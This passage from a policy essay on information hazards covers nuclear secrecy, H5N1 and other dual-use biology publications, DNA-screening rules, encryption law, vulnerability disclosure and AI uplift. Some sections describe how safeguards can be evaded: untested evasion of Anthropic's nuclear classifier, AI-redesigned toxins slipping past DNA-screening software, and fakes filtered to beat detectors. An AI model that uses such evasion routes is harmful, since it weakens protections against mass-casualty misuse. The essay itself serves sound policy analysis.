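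Controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, has been more effective than controlling information. Someone with a perfect design but no fissile material has almost no chance of success, so controlling the material keeps *u* low in the expected-harm formula even after the information has spread. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable for this reason, and argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They also stress that the controls required decades of diplomacy, a permanent international inspectorate and even military confrontation.

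Centrifuges are a good test of these explanations, because a country that can build them can enrich its own uranium. The knowledge spread through people as well as documents. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp) describes how an engineer, Zippe, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and was released in 1956. American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he eventually repeated his work at the University of Virginia. This led to new centrifuges in the United States and in the European countries behind the enrichment company Urenco. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, A. Q. Khan later took enrichment knowledge from Urenco to Pakistan. So the American government's request to four companies in the 1960s did not contain the technology for long.

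In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that even this kind of transfer is no longer necessary. He examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp also thinks a secret centrifuge programme would be very hard to detect.

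If Kemp is right, the chokepoint has been unreliable for decades, and neither secrecy nor control of technology can fully explain why so few countries have the bomb. Many countries seem to have been able to build one but decided not to. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

His argument applies to states more than to terrorists. A government can spend years building an enrichment plant, while a small group would probably have to steal or buy fissile material. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, thought that a terrorist group with technical skill and a lot of resources could make a bomb. Guarding fissile material is probably the most important defense against such groups. Keeping designs secret adds some protection because these groups have fewer experts who could work out the missing details.

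It is hard to be more precise because governments have used secrecy, material controls and diplomacy together, and nobody can observe what would have happened without one of them.

### Nuclear questions to a chatbot

An AI developer that wants to keep its model from revealing nuclear secrets does not officially know what those secrets are. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department. The NNSA spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that left out the underlying classified information. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones.

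Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a test of a classifier on artificial prompts, which avoided exposing classified data or users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

These figures are weak evidence about false alarms. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so dividing the overall error rate by the miss rate (3.8% ÷ 5.2%) shows that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, which implies about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, if one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were concerning, a 1% error rate would produce about ten false alarms for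 every real case.

Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about current events. A further step that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but it does not show how well the classifier would work against someone who knows about it and tries to evade it. Like any filter outside the weights, the classifier also does nothing to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

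### Restricted Data in an AI model

Zhang and Henderson argue that the 1954 Act may already apply to AI. If a model gives someone instructions for a nuclear weapon, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government made a similar argument about Morland. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might also be born secret if people could extract the information from them.

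The *Progressive* ruling is a weak foundation for this, because it was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The Act's criminal penalties also require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think that a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove either one. If so, the law would give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers they find.

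Applying the Act to individual chatbot answers would also be difficult. Under the 1998 rule that Quist describes, the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary has to decide personally, and in writing, that privately produced information is Restricted Data. Officials can do this for one laser process every few years, but not for millions of answers. They could more easily make one decision about a whole model before its release. Zhang and Henderson recommend clear thresholds and a formal process for government testing. They want these to cover small developers too, which may lack the informal contacts with officials that large companies have.

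Zhang and Henderson are unsure whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. The most important of those steps is still getting the fissile material, which a model's answer cannot supply.

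## Control of dangerous biological research

No material or equipment needed for biological weapons can be controlled as reliably as the fissile material needed for nuclear weapons. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, and hospitals, breweries and vaccine factories use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. Microbes also reproduce, so a thief with one tube of virus can grow more, and a contagious virus can keep spreading after its release.

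Secrecy also does more harm in biology than in nuclear weapons research, because vaccine makers and disease surveillance teams need much of what an attacker would want, while few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design a warhead. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Publication can do harm even without an attacker, if a well-meaning laboratory repeats an experiment and the organism escapes.

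The United States has no equivalent of Restricted Data for biology. Its government has instead argued over individual papers, attached conditions to research funding and, more recently, set rules for buying synthetic DNA.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The virus did not spread from person to person. Two teams funded by the US government then altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The results suggested that H5N1 might one day start a human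 pandemic without anyone altering it.

Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The *New York Times* ran an editorial about "an engineered doomsday". In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was public, so restrictions could contain only the data hazard.

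US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel founded in 2004, to review both papers. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds, and that accidents in other laboratories were a secondary worry. Authorised researchers would still have received the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board had no legal power over publication, but both journals held the papers back. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this type of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

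The researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and then revised their papers. The board reconsidered the papers on 29 and 30 March, with the help of a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The Scientist reports that the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary accepted this advice on 20 April.

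NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the members disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would enable. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help an attacker in the near term, but the minority thought they did appear to be both. The majority also expected the results to help surveillance teams recognise dangerous strains and help officials choose vaccines, and worried that American censorship would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread, and that looking for the laboratory mutations might distract people from more important natural ones.

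The reversal is weak evidence that the first decision was wrong, because the board had new facts and was judging different manuscripts. Kawaoka thought the board had also come to understand the public health value of the work better, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. There was also no system for sharing the details only with people who needed them, so the choice was between publishing them to everyone and withholding them from nearly everyone. The board called for such a system and noted that it raised complicated legal questions.

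*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper in an attack, but biological attacks are so rare that we can infer little about the risk from this.

The American board had no legal power to stop a paper, but the Dutch government claimed one. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because European rules on dual-use exports cover technical information as well as goods. He applied under protest and received the licence within weeks, in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the rules exempt basic scientific research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the main question.

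### Four other publications

The H5N1 dispute was unusually public. In four other cases, researchers or journals made the decision with much less outside interference.

| Publication | Result | What the authors disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice | Full results |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | US government scientists and colleagues rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 pandemic | Full results, after a quick review by NSABB |
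| New botulinum toxin, 2013 | Californian researchers reported a toxin that they thought existing antitoxins could not stop | Results without the genetic sequence |
| Horsepox, 2018 | Canadian researchers built a relative of the smallpox virus from DNA they had ordered | Full results, after two other journals had declined the paper |

The mousepox researchers were working on pest control and did not expect to make a deadlier virus. A committee that had read only their proposal might well have approved it. Their case is a good argument for reviewing risky research while it is under way, because by the time someone writes a paper, the dangerous result already exists and several people know about it.

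*Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) contrasts the 1918 and H5N1 decisions. NSABB quickly supported publication of the 1918 work, with little public debate, although that virus had certainly spread between people and killed tens of millions. The board's first response to H5N1 looks inconsistent by comparison. One possible defence is that many people in 2005 had some immunity to flu strains related to the 1918 virus, while few would have had any to H5N1. But Fouchier's remarks and the headlines that followed probably also made approval harder.

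The botulinum researchers withheld sensitive details from publication, as NSABB had wanted the H5N1 researchers to do. A single sequence is easy to leave out of a paper, but Lewis and colleagues point out that omitting it also made the botulinum researchers' exaggerated claim harder to check.

The horsepox synthesis exposed two gaps in the system. The work was done in Canada with support from a private company interested in a vaccine, so conditions on American research grants did not apply. And since a paper needs only one willing journal, the most permissive editor decides whether it is published, much as in the unilateralist's curse. The first two journals may have declined the paper for reasons other than security. Its defenders could point out that researchers had already synthesised poliovirus in 2002, so the general idea was not new. Critics were more concerned that the horsepox virus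 was much larger than poliovirus and closely related to smallpox.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

These disputes matter less if an attacker could do little with a published paper. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with several trained scientists, spent years in the early 1990s trying to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. Its members could read the scientific literature, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its 1995 sarin attack on Tokyo trains killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times.

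Aum's failure with anthrax is consistent with the view that written knowledge is not enough, but it doesn't show that the cult failed because it lacked tacit knowledge. Aum also lacked a dangerous strain of anthrax, and greater laboratory skill would not have made up for that.

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, in violation of a 1972 treaty it had signed. In 1979, an accidental release of its anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The programme had the strains, the money and tens of thousands of staff, but its experts could not transfer production between sites by sending instructions alone. When officials set up anthrax production at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, they sent experienced people as well as documents, and the plant still needed several years to get the process working.

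So a state willing to spend years can acquire the missing skills, but a rich and determined cult failed to. The cult's failure is somewhat reassuring about small groups, but both programmes predate cheap synthetic DNA and the automation of much laboratory work. A model that could replace the missing experience would make the failure even less reassuring. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed so far. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that models often gave novices incorrect advice in one laboratory trial.

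### American oversight since 2012

After the H5N1 dispute, American officials increasingly made their decisions before an experiment began. NSABB had recommended this because rejecting a proposal at the funding stage leaves no dangerous result to suppress. The White House issued the first policy in the table on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. Epstein's history is the source for the steps up to 2024.

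| Date | Step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal policy on dual-use research | Agencies review risky work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Work that makes H5N1 transmissible between mammals has to meet seven conditions |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No money for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, unless urgently needed |
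| December 2017 | Health department framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Officials above the funding agency review each proposal |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | Suspends dangerous research and orders stricter rules |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk life sciences research | Bans federal funding for seven types of outcome |

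Two of the 2013 conditions are especially relevant to information hazards. One required that the altered virus could arise through natural evolution, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would probably never exist outside the laboratory, studying it protects people from very little, while an escape could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping this principle. The other condition required that researchers expect to share their findings broadly. A funder following this rule would turn down a project whose results were too dangerous to publish, instead of funding it and arguing about secrecy later.

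The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, which had mistakenly sent out live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. One group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were hard to assess because the results were often unexpected. The mousepox case shows that hazards can be unexpected too, so unpredictability is also a reason for caution.

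President Trump's May 2025 order led to a much stricter policy, dated 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026). It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The policy explicitly allows an information hazard to count as a harm. A new independent body must review work that might produce one of these outcomes, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

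Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised this kind of work, welcomes the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he says it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the resurrection of the 1918 virus. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

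Even some supporters of tighter control have doubts about the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, says in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, that the policy could turn out to be too loose or too strict. The article also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which is an odd target for a policy that grew out of fear of pandemics, because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

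The vagueness partly results from the policy's broader scope. Earlier dual-use rules relied on lists of pathogens, which were easy to apply but missed anything new. The 2026 policy covers every biological agent, so scientists have to predict whether their work could do serious harm to society. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, clearly defined criteria. The policy's strictness in practice will depend largely on the agencies' guidance, which they had to issue by mid-November 2026. Universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until the guidance and the new review system are in place.

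The ban leaves out two large areas. The first is privately funded research, although the government says it will explore further measures. The second is purely computational work, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a Stanford team that has already used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. The policy applies once a federally funded researcher plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. That is a sensible place to intervene, but it protects people only if someone can also control this step for researchers without federal grants.

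### Screening DNA orders

Turning a digital design into an organism usually requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding chokepoint. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening, so they may tend to be optimistic about it.

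Nucleic acid suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private developers wrote screening software for the industry. In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace those rules, and the replacement was issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

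Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's main changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, so suppliers can no longer just vouch for their own screening. Screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop DNA printers will have to refuse jobs that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

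These screening rules have an obvious weakness, which is that they bind only buyers with federal funding, and a terrorist is unlikely to have any. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier in the American market. Support for such a law is unusually wide. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter, alongside leaders of the companies that make the DNA. The AI companies give up very little by signing, since the duties and their cost would fall on the DNA makers.

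American law would not apply directly to suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt screening anyway to keep their American customers, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Monrad and colleagues would consider it a victory if, by 2030, more than 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of suppliers recognised dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those detected a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72% chance of being detected. An attacker would not choose at random, so they also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax. That information is itself a small information hazard, but withholding it makes it harder for the public to judge how well screening works.

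In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the immunologist Gigi Gronvall supports screening but calls it only one of many tools, since researchers can also alter organisms without synthesising their DNA from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

### Mirror life and redesigned proteins

Two recent papers in *Science* show how scientists now handle disclosure when they see the danger in advance. One, published in December 2024, was a warning by 38 scientists against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and natural organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems might not recognise it and that natural predators might not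 be able to eat it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells.

Publishing the warning and a long technical report alerted potential attackers to an exceptionally dangerous possibility. Szilard had tried to keep a similar possibility quiet in 1939, when a nuclear chain reaction was only a few years away and several governments were able to pursue it. The warning estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require major advances, so an attacker could do almost nothing with the idea in the meantime. Scientists working towards mirror life for harmless reasons could stop, and funders could stop paying for it. The American policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms among the outcomes it bars. As 虎嗅网 points out, no government has yet banned such research by law, and scientists disagree about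 whether one should.

The second paper, from October 2025, described an existing weakness in DNA-screening software. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, without making any of them, and found that the software failed to recognise many of the new versions. The team told the software's developers before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

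The published paper reports the general finding but omits the sensitive data and some of the code. *Science* agreed to this, and an independent organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now holds the withheld material. It checks applicants' identity and purpose and gives them access in tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous files. NSABB had asked for a similar mechanism in 2012.

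It was also an easier case than H5N1. Most of the people who needed the data worked for a few screening companies and laboratories, and they had a partial remedy before the paper came out. Flu surveillance involves health agencies in many countries, some of which might resent having to ask a foreign body for permission. Tiered access also works only if nobody who receives the files leaks them.

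## Bomb manuals, encryption and software flaws: cases where openness prevailed

Governments have sometimes tried to restrict dangerous information or software and then narrowed or dropped the restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the examples of bomb-making instructions, encryption and bug-finding tools to argue that governments should not restrict each new technology by default.

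### Bomb-making instructions

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such information. Her first draft covered anyone with reason to know that people could use the information to make a bomb. A civil liberties lawyer objected that this could have made newspapers liable just for describing the Oklahoma City bomb, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995).

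In June the Senate passed a narrower version that applied only to people who intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime. House and Senate negotiators removed even that version and asked for a study instead. The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) found that anyone could easily get detailed instructions, and that criminals had apparently relied on them in a number of cases.

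The report also explained why a law would have to depend on what the publisher intends or knows. American courts do not let the government punish people for publishing lawfully obtained facts merely because someone will foreseeably misuse them. But a person who teaches a particular taxpayer how to cheat on a return is helping to commit fraud, even if the return isn't due for months, and free speech is no defence. The case is harder when a publisher hopes that unknown readers will commit crimes. The Department of Justice thought the government could punish such a publisher but might struggle to prove his purpose.

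Congress passed the law in 1999. Feinstein had revived it after the school killings in Littleton, Colorado, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* quotes her on "a steady stream of incidents" in which young people used the internet to build bombs. The law allows up to 20 years in prison for someone who distributes information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The same test applies to instructions for a biological weapon and a pipe bomb, so under this law a person with no criminal purpose may publish either.

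This is good evidence for the tool view, because Congress considered a rule based on foreseeable misuse and chose one based on knowing help. But the Constitution left legislators little choice, so the law does not show that they thought publication was safe. A ban would also have achieved little. Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution* that terrorists would go to a library instead, where nobody could trace them. The online manuals therefore had a low *u* in the expected-harm formula, but an AI model's may be higher.

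### Encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without the right key. Banks need it, but it also helps terrorists and foreign armies hide their plans. For much of the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. It also began a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had published encryption software on the internet, but closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

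Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his paper, his instructions in English or his source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. He sued in 1995. By the following year, the rules let people export printed source code freely but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. Protesters wore encryption code on T-shirts. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest too. The rules did not cover hash functions, common programs that condense data, and he wanted to show how easily people could build encryption from one. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

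In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges sided with Bernstein. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. They rejected the government's argument that code is different because it can also control a computer. They also objected to the licensing process because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, cases referred to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

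The ruling settled less than people sometimes suggest, because the court withdrew it within months so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, officials changed the rules in January 2000 to allow licence exemptions for publicly available source code. The rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, he lost in 2003 because the judge found he had no standing to sue.

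In April 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The court accepted that national security can outweigh this protection, but required the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment* reports that the judges sent the case back to a lower court. So the lawsuits put pressure on the government, but officials made the decisive change.

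Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The harm from releasing it is hard to estimate because nobody can count the plots it has hidden. The benefit is clearer because encryption, unlike instructions for making a virus, protects the people who use it by making them harder to rob or spy on.

The reasoning in Bernstein's case may not extend to model weights. The judges relied on the fact that people write source code for others to read, and left open whether the Constitution protects object code, the version a computer runs. Weights seem closer to object code, since nobody learns much from reading the ten numbers that Howard printed. A supporter of open models could reply that researchers study and exchange weights to test one another's ideas.

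The Ninth Circuit judges also recognised a narrow exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security, citing the *Progressive* case. The government had not claimed that encryption was dangerous enough to qualify. It might make that claim about a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but would probably struggle to prove that the danger was immediate.

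### Why a patch helps defenders

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can publish it at once (full disclosure) or first give the maker time to fix it (coordinated disclosure). Supporters of full disclosure argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that users deserve a chance to protect themselves. Coordinated disclosure often delays publication by only about a month.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) why publishing flaws often makes software safer. A programmer can usually write a correction, called a patch, that removes the flaw completely within weeks. The software's maker can send the patch to millions of computers through automatic updates, or fix a website for all its users at once. The published information is then useless against any computer that has the patch.

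A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let *q* be the chance that attackers already know about a flaw, *S* the number of days it would remain if nobody disclosed it, and *R* the number of days between publication and the patch reaching users. If attackers either know about the flaw from the start or never find it, publication shortens the expected time in which they can use it when

*R* < *qS*.

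Suppose there is a 20% chance that attackers know about a flaw that would last 500 days if kept secret. Secrecy then exposes users for an expected 100 days, whereas publication exposes them for 30 days if the patch takes that long. But if the chance is only 2%, secrecy exposes them for an expected 10 days, and publication is worse. Coordinated disclosure reduces *R* because the patch is ready when the flaw is announced, although users who are slow to install it remain exposed. The calculation also somewhat understates the risk of publication, because far more attackers can use a flaw once it is public.

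### Software compared with pathogens

Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions about other fields. The table applies some of them to three kinds of knowledge.

| | How fast can defenders make a fix? | How widely can they apply it? | Would attackers have found it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Often within weeks | To most users, through updates | Often |
| How to make a new virus | In months or years, if at all | Only by treating or vaccinating people | Less often, because it takes scientific skill |
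| How to imitate people with AI | Detectors may help, but attackers can learn to evade them | Only by changing how people communicate | Some states would, but many criminals would not |

HIV still has no vaccine after decades of research, so *R* can be unlimited for a virus. Even the unusually fast COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year, and billions of people then needed doses. Scientists were still right to publish the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, because it was already spreading and secrecy would have held back vaccine makers without preventing anything. That argument does not apply to a new virus that exists only in a laboratory or on a computer.

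Computer scientists can apply their field's habit of disclosing flaws in places where it doesn't fit. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker, so knowledge about nuclear weapons may not help defenders at all.

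They expect publication to be most useful to attackers who have the skill to use a discovery but not to make it. Who these attackers are depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea helps experts, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. An open-weight release therefore helps attackers with little money, who might gain little from an academic paper alone.

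Shevlane and Dafoe would ask which rule the whole field should follow, and would ignore scientists' common argument that a result is harmless to publish because somebody else soon will. This approach is sensible for a government or professional body that can make such a rule, but less helpful to a single laboratory with no influence over its rivals. Joliot refused to keep his fission results secret in 1939 partly because he had no such influence.

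### The debate over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but initially withheld its larger versions, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington published a model called Grover, designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat.

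Shevlane and Dafoe think that both sides relied too much on the comparison with software. Criminals, for example, had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects AI-generated voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls. Detectors can also miss the best fakes. When the Grover team filtered its model's articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, until the team retrained the detector on many of them.

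They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so publishing could still be worthwhile in many of those cases. Their examples were mostly fraud and propaganda, and they wrote before models could do much to help with biology.

### Automated bug-finding tools

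Software flaws found with AI are still fixed with patches, so the history of earlier bug-finding tools is more relevant. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program many unusual inputs until something goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan say that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and that anyone could download them for free. Attackers could use these tools too, but they came to be used mainly for defence. Organisations that defend software paid for much of their development, and a program's owner usually has better access to it than an outsider does.

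Before this success, computer worms caused billions of dollars in losses, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action to improve security might have prevented some of this damage, and that AI could upset the balance again. They also accept that restricting the most capable models might help in the short run, but they expect open-weight models to catch up within months.

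A language model that can break into systems as well as find their flaws may help attackers more than a fuzzer does. Large software companies can run it on their own code and fix the problems before release. Many hospitals, schools and power companies have few security staff, and some cannot easily update old equipment. *R* may therefore be long for them even when a patch exists. A delay before release would be most useful if someone used it to fix these systems.

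### What carries over to AI models

People cite these cases because openness turned out tolerably well, so the cases are not a fair sample of what happens when dangerous knowledge spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention that terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept more government surveillance. Openness about a technology can reduce people's liberty later, if governments respond to attacks by watching everyone more closely.

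The possible losses were also much smaller than those from a pandemic. A pandemic that killed a million people would be as deadly as about 6,000 Oklahoma City bombings. A restriction that is not worthwhile for bomb manuals could therefore be worthwhile for pathogens, even if it stopped far fewer attacks.

The software cases give developers a fairly good reason to share a model's ability to find bugs, perhaps after a delay, but little reason to share its ability to help someone make a virus. A general-purpose model may have both abilities, though, and anyone who downloads its weights gets every ability the developer has not managed to remove.

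## How much a model adds to an attacker's abilities

Much of the disagreement about releasing AI models is over uplift, or how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. Uplift determines the increase in an attacker's chance of success, which is *u* in the expected-harm formula. Researchers have tried to measure uplift with written tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. Their results range from no clear benefit in laboratory work to a fourfold rise in the odds of answering a test question correctly.

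### The choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. Someone who thinks such models make a kind of misuse worse should:

1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
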